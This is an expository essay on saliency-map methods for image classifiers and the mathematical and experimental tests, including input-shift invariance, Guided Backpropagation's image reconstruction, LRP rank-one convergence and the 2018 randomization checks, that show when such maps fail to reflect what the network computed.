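# Sanity checks for saliency maps as a precedent for correcting interpretability research

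## What saliency maps are and how they were judged before the tests

A saliency map is a picture showing how much each feature of a neural network's input, usually each pixel of an image, mattered to the network's prediction. Each feature gets a score, and a colour scale turns the scores into bright and dark regions. Researchers also call the picture an attribution map, a sensitivity map or a heatmap, and they call the procedure that produces it a saliency method. Many new saliency methods appeared after 2013, and their inventors judged the results largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) later showed with a few simple tests that judging by eye was unreliable.

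The network is usually an image classifier. It runs an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and returns a number, the class score, for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The class with the highest score is the prediction. The layers contain numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Many layers end in a ReLU, the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The gradient of a class score is a list of derivatives, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes it in a single backward pass from the score through the layers to the pixels.

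Researchers offered saliency maps as a way to check these systems. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed that human experts use the maps to verify a classification and study the highlighted regions further. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggested that a map could show a doctor which part of a scan had led a network to its diagnosis.

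The most concrete case concerned bias. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% test accuracy, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps suggested a fault, and the image counts and the retraining confirmed it independently. Most users of a map have no such confirmation, so they need the map itself to depend on what the network learned.

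### The methods

In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $S(x)$ is the score of the class under study, $E(x)$ is the saliency map, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The plainest method is Gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to large image classifiers:

$$E_{\text{Gradient}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each pixel's value is the sensitivity of the class score to that pixel, measured by the derivative. This is justified because the network behaves almost like a linear model near any one image, and the derivatives are that model's weights. For display, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the derivatives and kept the largest among each pixel's colour channels.

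Gradient x Input goes one step further:

$$E_{\text{G×I}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

It multiplies the sensitivity by the pixel's own value, which turns it into something like a contribution to the score.

Gradient and Gradient x Input can rank the same pixels differently. Suppose a model scores two-pixel images with $S = 2x_{\text{left}} + 4x_{\text{right}}$, and in one image the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right pixel 0.2. The score is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Gradient gives (2, 4) for every image, so it ranks the right pixel higher. Gradient x Input gives (1.8, 0.8) for this image, so it ranks the left pixel higher. Neither map is wrong, because Gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a change in each pixel, while Gradient x Input measures how much each pixel contributed to this image's score.

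Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the input has side effects. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted in the map, however much the classifier depends on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce one in the map, even where the gradient has none.

Gradient has a weakness of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated it with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the variable clearly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), needs a reference input $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image:

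$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and multiplies the average by the difference between them. In the flat example, with 0 as the reference input, the average gradient is one half and the difference is 2, so the variable's attribution is 1, the full change in the output. On a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so IG reduces to $(x - x')$ times the weights. The choice of reference input matters a good deal. For the two-pixel model, a black reference input gives (1.8, 0.8) again, while a white one, with both pixels at 1, gives (−0.2, −3.2), which reverses the ranking by magnitude.

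Two other methods change the backward pass itself. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced DeconvNet, and Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, adapted it into Guided Backpropagation (GBP). Both differ from Gradient in what they do at each ReLU. Let $f$ be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, $R^{\text{in}}$ the signal that arrives there on the way back, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ a switch that equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Then

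$$\text{DeconvNet: } R^{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[R^{\text{in}} > 0]\, R^{\text{in}} \qquad \text{GBP: } R^{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[f > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R^{\text{in}} > 0]\, R^{\text{in}}$$

DeconvNet blocks negative signals; GBP also blocks everything at units that were off on the forward pass. An ordinary gradient uses only the switch $\mathbf{1}[f > 0]$. With invented numbers for three units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
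|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving on the way back | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Gradient passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| GBP passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

What comes out at the pixels is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju and colleagues took the last such layer and computed

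$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid cells. Each feature map thus counts in proportion to its average gradient, and the sum shows roughly where the evidence for the class lies, on a grid of perhaps 14 by 14 cells. To regain fine detail they enlarged this grid to the size of the image and multiplied it by the GBP map, which gives Guided Grad-CAM:

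$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

SmoothGrad and VarGrad are wrappers that fit around any of these methods. Both add random noise $g_i$ to the image $N$ times and compute a map each time:

$$E_{\text{SmoothGrad}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad E_{\text{VarGrad}}(x) = \text{Var}_i\big[E(x + g_i)\big]$$

SmoothGrad shows the average of the noisy maps, VarGrad their variance. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples.

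Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues, starts with the score as a stock of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Unit $i$, with activation $a_i$, receives from each unit $k$ above it a share of $k$'s relevance equal to its share of $k$'s input, so total relevance is the same in every layer. LRP is a family of such rules. A common one, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator of that share to keep it away from zero. On the two-pixel model the basic rule gives (1.8, 0.8), the same as Gradient x Input. According to Adebayo and colleagues, who cite Ancona and others, the ε-rule is equivalent to Gradient x Input in any ReLU network without additive constants.

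### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A saliency map is plausible if it highlights what a person would point to, and faithful if it reflects what the network actually computed. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the map highlights the bird. The map would look just as plausible if the network had relied on the branch and the sky, because the viewer can only compare the map with the photograph and cannot see the computation. A faithful map can also look implausible. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow, while a map that outlined the animal would hide the fault.

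Checking a saliency map's faithfulness directly would require a correct map to compare it with, and none exists. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) explained in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that such a ground truth would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decisions, which is the knowledge people wanted saliency methods to supply. When a map looks odd, the fault may therefore lie with either the network or the method.

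Gradient maps often scatter bright pixels all over the image. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that these pixels might be central to the network's decision, but they favoured the explanation that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images a person cannot tell apart, and they showed such fluctuations for a single pixel. Averaging maps over similar images helps if they are right, but if the network does depend on the scattered pixels, averaging makes the map prettier and less faithful. A person cannot tell which is the case by looking at the averaged map.

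### Assessment until 2017

Most researchers still judged the maps by eye. Springenberg and colleagues recommended GBP because it gave sharper pictures than earlier methods. Smilkov and colleagues, citing the lack of ground truth, inspected 200 random images for "visual coherence", meaning highlights on the object and none on the background. Such inspection tests whether a map looks plausible, and it was usually done by the method's inventors. A 2018 review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, called the subjectivity of these judgments a major limitation of visualization approaches.

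There were early signs that a more attractive map was not necessarily more informative. Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects in the photograph each map depicted. Workers answered correctly for 53% of the DeconvNet maps and 44% of the GBP maps, although the researchers found the GBP maps more pleasing. For Guided Grad-CAM, the figure was 61%.

Researchers also scored saliency maps by how well they located objects. Simonyan and colleagues drew boxes around the objects that their Gradient maps highlighted and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations, while they had used only image labels. Selvaraju and colleagues later reported lower localization error for Grad-CAM than for Gradient. Sundararajan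 and colleagues objected that an object's surroundings can legitimately matter, as a leaf does for recognising a butterfly. A map that highlights the object scores well on localization whether or not the network used the object.

Deleting pixels comes closer to testing faithfulness, because it measures the network's own response. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this idea to score saliency methods. They disturbed the most salient regions first, step by step, and measured how quickly the class score fell, taking a faster fall as the sign of a better map. Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches, and took the effect on the class score as the standard for faithfulness. Grad-CAM's ranking of regions correlated with that standard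 at 0.254, and GBP's at 0.168, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods, although a correlation of 0.254 is weak support for that claim.

All these experiments used the original network without retraining it. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that an image with holes in it is unlike the training images, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that separated this artifact from a bad model or a bad method.

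So they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have. Completeness requires the values in a map to add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the reference input. Sensitivity requires a non-zero value for a feature if the image and the reference input differ only in that feature and receive different predictions. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that give the same output on every input. IG satisfies all three, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it is the only method that adds up gradients along a path and also treats interchangeable features alike.

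One can prove once that a method satisfies an axiom for every network, but the axiom can be weak. In the two-pixel model with a black reference input, the map (1.3, 1.3) adds up to 2.6 and so satisfies completeness, though it splits the score in half and ignores the weights. Bach and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own conservation rule, using a formula that obeys it but makes every pixel count in the same direction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep. That seems right, but it leaves a user who wants to know about one particular network with several maps that satisfy reasonable axioms.

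### Comparing two maps

Researchers can measure how similar two maps are even without knowing the correct map. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within a small window that moves across them. It is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones.

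Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For reference, Adebayo and colleagues compared Gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and two measures of similarity were both within 0.001 of zero. Spearman correlation also depends on whether the signs are dropped first. If every value in a map changes sign but not size, the correlation with the original map is −1 with the signs and 1 without them.

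## Mathematical reasons why some maps do not follow the model

For some saliency methods, researchers can derive from the formulas alone how a map must respond when the network or its input changes. Three papers published between 2017 and 2020 did this and supported their derivations with experiments on trained networks.

### Shifting the input

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, and which numbers stand for which colors is a convention. Black and white can be coded as 0 and 1, for example, or as −1 and 0. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a saliency map should not depend on this choice. Their requirement, which they called input invariance, is that if the network exactly cancels a shift of the input, the shift should not change the map.

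A network can cancel a shift in its first layer. Each unit there computes $z = w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds the unit's weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Suppose somebody adds the same vector $m$ to every image and also replaces $b$ with $b - w\cdot m$. Then

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every unit in the first layer has the same value as before, so the later layers and the class scores are also unchanged for every image. The weights are unchanged too, so the gradient at each shifted image equals the gradient at the original.

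A one-unit model with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$ gives the image $x = (1, 0.5)$ a score of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If every image is shifted by $m = (-1, -1)$, this image becomes (0, −0.5), and changing the bias to 0 − (−3) = 3 keeps the score at 0 − 0.5 + 3 = 2.5. Gradient gives (2, 1) for both models. Gradient x Input gives (2, 0.5) for the original and (0, −0.5) for the shifted one, so the left pixel goes from the highest attribution to zero although no prediction has changed.

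The second map shows contributions relative to white, because Gradient x Input measures them relative to the value 0, which means white in the shifted encoding. IG would give the same map for the original model with a white reference input: (1 − 1) × 2 = 0 for the left pixel and (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 for the right one. The first map shows contributions relative to black, but a viewer cannot tell from the picture which reference a map uses.

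Kindermans and colleagues ran the same experiment on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on pixels coded from 0 to 1. They then copied the network, changed the copy's biases as above and gave it the same digits coded from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Their accuracy had to match because the change in the biases cancels the shift in the input.

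The maps for Gradient and GBP were identical for the two networks, but those for Gradient x Input and the basic rule of LRP differed. IG's maps differed when the reference input was all zeros and were identical when it was a black image, meaning one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. SmoothGrad's maps matched only when those of the underlying method did. PatternAttribution, which some of the same researchers had invented, also produced identical maps, because it estimates a separate reference point for each unit from the covariance between the unit's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the data doesn't change that covariance.

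Passing this test is weak evidence by itself. GBP passes because it uses only the weights and the on/off states of the ReLUs, which are the same in both networks by construction. A procedure that returned the same picture for every network would also pass.

The black reference input works because it moves with the encoding: its value is 0 in the first network and −1 in the second. It moves by the same amount at every pixel, however, so it fails when the shift differs from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues showed this by adding a chequerboard pattern to every digit and adjusting the biases to cancel it. The chequerboard then appeared in the maps of Gradient x Input, of LRP and of IG with either reference input. Only PatternAttribution's map was unaffected. The two-pixel model shows the same thing if the uneven shift is (−1, 0):

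| | Original | Shift (−1, −1) | Shift (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Bias | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient x Input, or IG from zeros | (2, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| IG from the lowest pixel value | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| IG from a reference input shifted by $m$ | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

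Someone who knows the gradient can even choose the map in advance. To make Gradient x Input return a desired picture $\hat{s}$ for one particular image $x$, solve $\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\odot(x+m) = \hat{s}$ for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial S/\partial x} - x$$

where the division is pixel by pixel. In the two-pixel model, the target (0, 5) requires $m = (-1, 4.5)$. The image becomes (0, 5), the bias −2.5, and the score is still 2.5. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, so that the digit stayed visible. A cat showed up in the explanation of a digit for every attribution method they tried except PatternAttribution. A person would notice the cat, as they pointed out, but the same manipulation would be much harder to spot in a map for an audio or language model.

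The obvious defence of IG is that its attributions are defined relative to a reference input, so the reference has to be shifted along with the image. Sundararajan, one of IG's inventors, and Najmi made this an axiom, affine scale invariance, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). Their example is a model with temperature as an input, whose attribution should not depend on whether the temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius, the temperature is 20 °C and the reference is 0 °C. The attribution is 2. In Fahrenheit the temperature is 68, the reference 32 and the slope 0.1/1.8, which gives 36 × 0.1/1.8 = 2 again. Converting the temperature but leaving the reference at 0 would give about 3.8. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states the axiom in the same way, with the reference, the input and the model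 all adjusted together.

The defence holds for every constant shift, including the chequerboard and the cat. IG depends on the difference $x - x'$ and on the gradients along the line between the two points. Neither changes if both points move by $m$ and the network cancels $m$. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the MNIST experiment and objected that Kindermans and colleagues had let the black reference input move but kept the zero one fixed. Moving the zero reference by the same amount restored the original map for a uniform shift. Tan reported no such recovery for a cross-shaped shift, which is hard to reconcile with the algebra and probably reflects some detail of that experiment.

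So I do not think input invariance refutes IG, but it does rule out choosing the reference input by a fixed rule such as "all zeros" or "the darkest value" without knowing how the data were encoded. The choice matters for most of the map, because a pixel that matches the reference input always gets an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) noted in *A Note About*, a related criticism of IG, that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black reference input, those pixels stay blank whatever the network computes.

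Gradient x Input and the basic LRP rule have no reference input for the user to adjust, so the objection still applies to them unless the user knows the right encoding. Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising the data to undo the shift, but acknowledged that this corrects only the shifts one has thought of. They presented the work at a 2017 workshop, tested one small network on one dataset, and judged the maps by eye. The experiment's limits matter less than usual because the result follows from the formulas.

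### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

GBP passed that test, and people liked its crisp maps. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi gave an early warning about this crispness in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. A backward pass uses two records from the forward pass. One lists which ReLUs were on, and the other lists where max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, found that value. They ran AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on a photograph and kept both records fixed while they changed the unit being explained from the most active one to a random one, and then to a random positive mixture of all units. The maps hardly changed, especially when the backward pass started from deep layers. They concluded that the maps depended largely on the records and little on the choice of unit.

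"Salient Deconvolutional Networks" tested several methods, including DeSaliNet, which is close to GBP. It found that the sharp outlines came mainly from the extra ReLU in the backward pass. It compared the effect to a property of the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, each with a strength and a position (the phase). Scrambling the strengths while keeping the phases preserves the outlines of the original image.

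The records carry useful information. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to cut foreground objects out of 4,276 photographs and measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines. On AlexNet the overlap was 57% for Gradient and 56% for DeSaliNet, against 46% for a fixed blob that did not depend on the photograph. A map can therefore locate the object in a picture without showing why the network chose one class over another.

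Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained where the outlines come from. They analysed a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th small patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter and $V_{ij}$ the final-layer weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class under study. The class score is

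$$S = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,\max(w_i\cdot y_j,\, 0)$$

On the way back, each method adds up filters and places the sum on the patch. They differ in which filters they include and with what weight:

$$\text{Gradient: } \sum_i V_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,w_i \qquad \text{GBP: } \sum_i \max(V_{ij},0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,w_i$$

DeconvNet keeps the $\max(V_{ij},0)$ and drops the switch.

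In a toy case, the patch has two pixels, $y = (1, 0)$, and the eight filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each present once with $V = 1$ and once with $V = -1$. Only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to this patch.

- Gradient adds each responding filter once with a plus and once with a minus, which gives (0, 0).
- DeconvNet adds all four filters that have $V = 1$, whether or not they responded, which also gives (0, 0).
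- GBP adds only the responding filters with $V = 1$, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

GBP returns the patch at twice its brightness, so (1, 0) gives (2, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0, 2). The patch (1, 0) still gives (2, 0) if the sign of every $V$ is reversed, as it might be for another class.

With random weights, the sums for Gradient and DeconvNet do not cancel exactly, and what remains is noise. The argument for GBP still holds. Random filters point in all directions equally often, and the switch keeps the half with a positive component along the patch. Their sideways components average out, so their mean points in the direction of the patch. In the plain gradient, the positive and negative $V$s cancel this mean, but in GBP the backward ReLU removes the negative ones, so the mean remains. Adding up the overlapping patches gives the whole image. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough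 filters GBP approximates the input image whatever the class, while Gradient and DeconvNet approach Gaussian noise. The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, treats all patches as equally strong and ignores the image's borders.

The number of filters needed depends on how many inputs each filter has, so local connections matter. Nie and colleagues estimated that a layer whose filters each cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours needs at most about a thousand filters to bring the error below 0.1. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so a layer of such units would need vastly more. This matched their experiments, in which GBP produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters but only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with the image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 70,000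 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

DeconvNet needs max-pooling to do the same. The largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to a filter that responded, so the pooling record roughly substitutes for the missing switch. This substitute is sometimes wrong, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the small random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a picture of the cat.

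The theory is weaker for trained networks, whose filters do not point in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges drop out and GBP recovers only part of the image. This fits the clean outlines and empty backgrounds of real GBP maps. Nie and colleagues compared the incoming weights of two units in VGG-16, a standard 16-layer classifier, and found nearly identical histograms. They used this to argue that the remaining picture does not depend on the class, but it is weak evidence, because two units can have the same histogram and still attach the large weights to quite different inputs.

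The experiments on the trained network provide stronger evidence. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. It was much larger for Gradient than for GBP or DeconvNet. This result also limits the 2016 warning. Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen little change in Gradient's maps too, but they judged a few pictures by eye. In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. Gradient's map changed markedly, while GBP's and DeconvNet's stayed almost the same.

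GBP therefore shows which parts of the image get through a trained network's convolutional filters. This can be useful information about the network, but it does not explain why the network scored one class higher than another, which is what people usually want to learn from a saliency map.

### Why some backward passes lose the top layers

Many LRP rules change what happens at the linear layers. A popular one, the $z^+$-rule, passes relevance back in proportion to positive contributions only:

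$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{\max(a_i w_{ik},\, 0)}{\sum_h \max(a_h w_{hk},\, 0)}\, R_k$$

For a given image, each layer's step is multiplication by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries. The whole map is a product

$$E = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

where $v$ is the starting signal, with the score of the chosen class in one position and zeros elsewhere. The choice of class enters only through $v$, at the far right of the product.

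Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that long products of this kind approach a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix can be written $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any signal $v$ from the top of the network gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, where $\gamma^T v$ is a single number. The signal can therefore change only the brightness or sign of the pattern $c$, and differences in brightness disappear when researchers rescale the maps for display.

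Powers of a small matrix show how quickly this can happen. Let every layer use the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Number of layers | First column | Second column | Cosine between the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 0.9989 |
| 3 | (13, 8) | (8, 5) | 0.99998 |
| 4 | (34, 21) | (21, 13) | 0.9999995 |

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the signal (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", the two columns in the last row are their four-layer maps. Scaled so that the brighter pixel is 1, the maps are (1, 0.618) and (1, 0.619), which would look identical on a screen.

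The columns become parallel because each new column is a mixture of the old ones with non-negative weights. For example, (5, 3) is twice (2, 1) plus (1, 1). Such a mixture lies between the vectors it combines, so the columns occupy an ever narrower cone. Negative entries can keep the signals apart, but they do not guarantee it. The columns of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) are at right angles in every power, but the columns of some other matrices with negative entries still become parallel.

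The theorem applies to infinite products whose matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A real network has a finite number of layers, and in the example the columns never become exactly parallel. Some information about the class survives in distant decimal places, where rounding or the colour scale hides it. Convolutional layers also mix only neighbouring positions, so their columns align more slowly than those of dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below.

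Sixt and colleagues measured the alignment in real networks. They replaced the signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors, passed both back by the method's rules and computed the cosine between the results at each earlier layer. In convolutional layers they computed it separately at each position of the feature map. They called the measure cosine similarity convergence and took its median over 200 photographs with five random vectors each. Their large networks were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier in which shortcuts carry each block's input past the block.

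| Method | Alignment of random signals | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| $z^+$-rule (Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, LRP-α1β0) | Strong and fast | Theorem and measurement |
| LRP-α2β1, which subtracts negative contributions | Strong | Measurement |
| LRP-α5β4, which weights both signs heavily | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 | Measurement |
| PatternNet, a sibling of PatternAttribution | Strong and fast | Partial argument and measurement |
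| PatternAttribution | Strong but slower | Measurement |
| GBP, DeconvNet and RectGrad (a stricter GBP) | Strong | Measurement; the theorem does not apply |
| Basic LRP rule, equal to Gradient x Input here | None | Measurement |
| DeepLIFT | None | Measurement |

The median cosine reached at least 0.99 except in the last two rows and, in part, for LRP-α5β4. It exceeded 0.999999 for LRP-α1β0 on a small six-layer network. GBP and its relatives differ because they apply a ReLU to the signal itself, so no fixed matrix describes their backward pass. Sixt and colleagues relied on Nie and colleagues' explanation for these methods.

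DeepLIFT avoids the problem by mixing positive and negative signals. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and sends back the differences in two streams, one positive and one negative. At a linear layer, the positive stream collects positive signals through positive weights and negative signals through negative weights, so the two streams keep mixing and can cancel each other. Sixt and colleagues built a version without the mixing, in which the positive stream used only positive weights and the negative stream only negative ones. That version converged, as the theory predicts. This is the paper's most persuasive experiment because it changes only the suspected cause.

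Sixt and colleagues also checked the effect on finished maps. For one photograph, the normalised LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by a total of 0.000371. Across their test images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. PatternAttribution is one of the converging methods, although it was the only attribution method to pass every input-shift test that Kindermans and colleagues ran.

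They suggested that few users had noticed the flaw because users could always blame the network for an odd map, and because photographs in the usual datasets contain one kind of object, so nobody had reason to compare the maps for two classes. The flaw may do little harm in some uses. For example, researchers had used LRP-α1β0 to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where low-level features may be enough and there is no competing evidence for another class.

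LRP's developers had moved away from using one rule for the whole network. Sarpong and Commey describe applying different rules to different layers, which in experiments gave more faithful maps than any single rule. Sixt and colleagues tested two such composites, with the basic rule in the dense layers at the top and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 the maps responded to changes at the top, but mostly by becoming brighter or dimmer in whole regions. The details inside each region stayed the same, because the alignment began as soon as the signal entered the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50 the composite did not help much, because the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, which a few 3 × 3 filters can mix completely. The γ-rule, another LRP rule, strengthens positive contributions but keeps the negative ones, so the theorem does not cover it, and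 Sixt and colleagues did not measure it.

Several of LRP's inventors responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). The paper criticizes the 2018 randomization test, but two of its points also bear on the rank-one result. The first comes from an experiment in which they covered parts of photographs with a blurred copy, starting with the parts each map ranked highest, and measured how the class probability changed. GBP and several LRP variants identified the influential regions clearly better than Gradient, Gradient x Input or IG.

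This does not contradict the theory. Convolutional filters respond to objects, and covering an object lowers the score of its class, so a map built from the filters' responses can rank regions well even if it would be almost the same for any other class. The converging methods may well be the better choice for a user who wants to know where in the picture the network found something.

They also argue that faithful maps should stay somewhat similar when the top layers change. A network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel for any $g$, so a faithful map must leave it blank. In their experiments with a γ-rule composite on VGG-16, a lake surface and a stretch of grass were irrelevant in the maps both before and after they randomized the top of the network.

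The argument explains shared blank areas, but not why the pixels that $\phi$ responds to should keep the same relative weights for every class, since $g$ is where the network weighs the evidence for a Persian cat against that for a spaniel.

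## The 2018 randomization tests and the first reply

Each proof about a saliency method covers one kind of backward pass, so a new method needs a new proof. In 2018, researchers at Google Brain proposed an experiment that works for any method. They draw the map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and draw the map again for the same image. Replacing the weights erases everything the network learned from its training data, so if the map stays the same, it cannot have shown anything the network learned.

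Every saliency method ignores some changes to a network, often harmlessly. Adding a constant to the class score, for example, doesn't change the Gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed rejecting a method when it ignores a change that matters for the task. Maps used to find out why a network makes mistakes, for instance, need to depend on the weights. Passing a randomization test shows only that a method uses the weights somehow, because a method can respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

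### The workshop paper

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented a first version of the experiment in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They tested Inception v3, a deep network built from blocks of convolutional layers and trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and two small networks for MNIST digits, one convolutional and one fully connected. Starting at the output, they randomized the weights one layer or block at a time until the whole network was random, and drew a new map after each step. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the absolute values of each new map and the original, averaged over 200 images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten very different classes.

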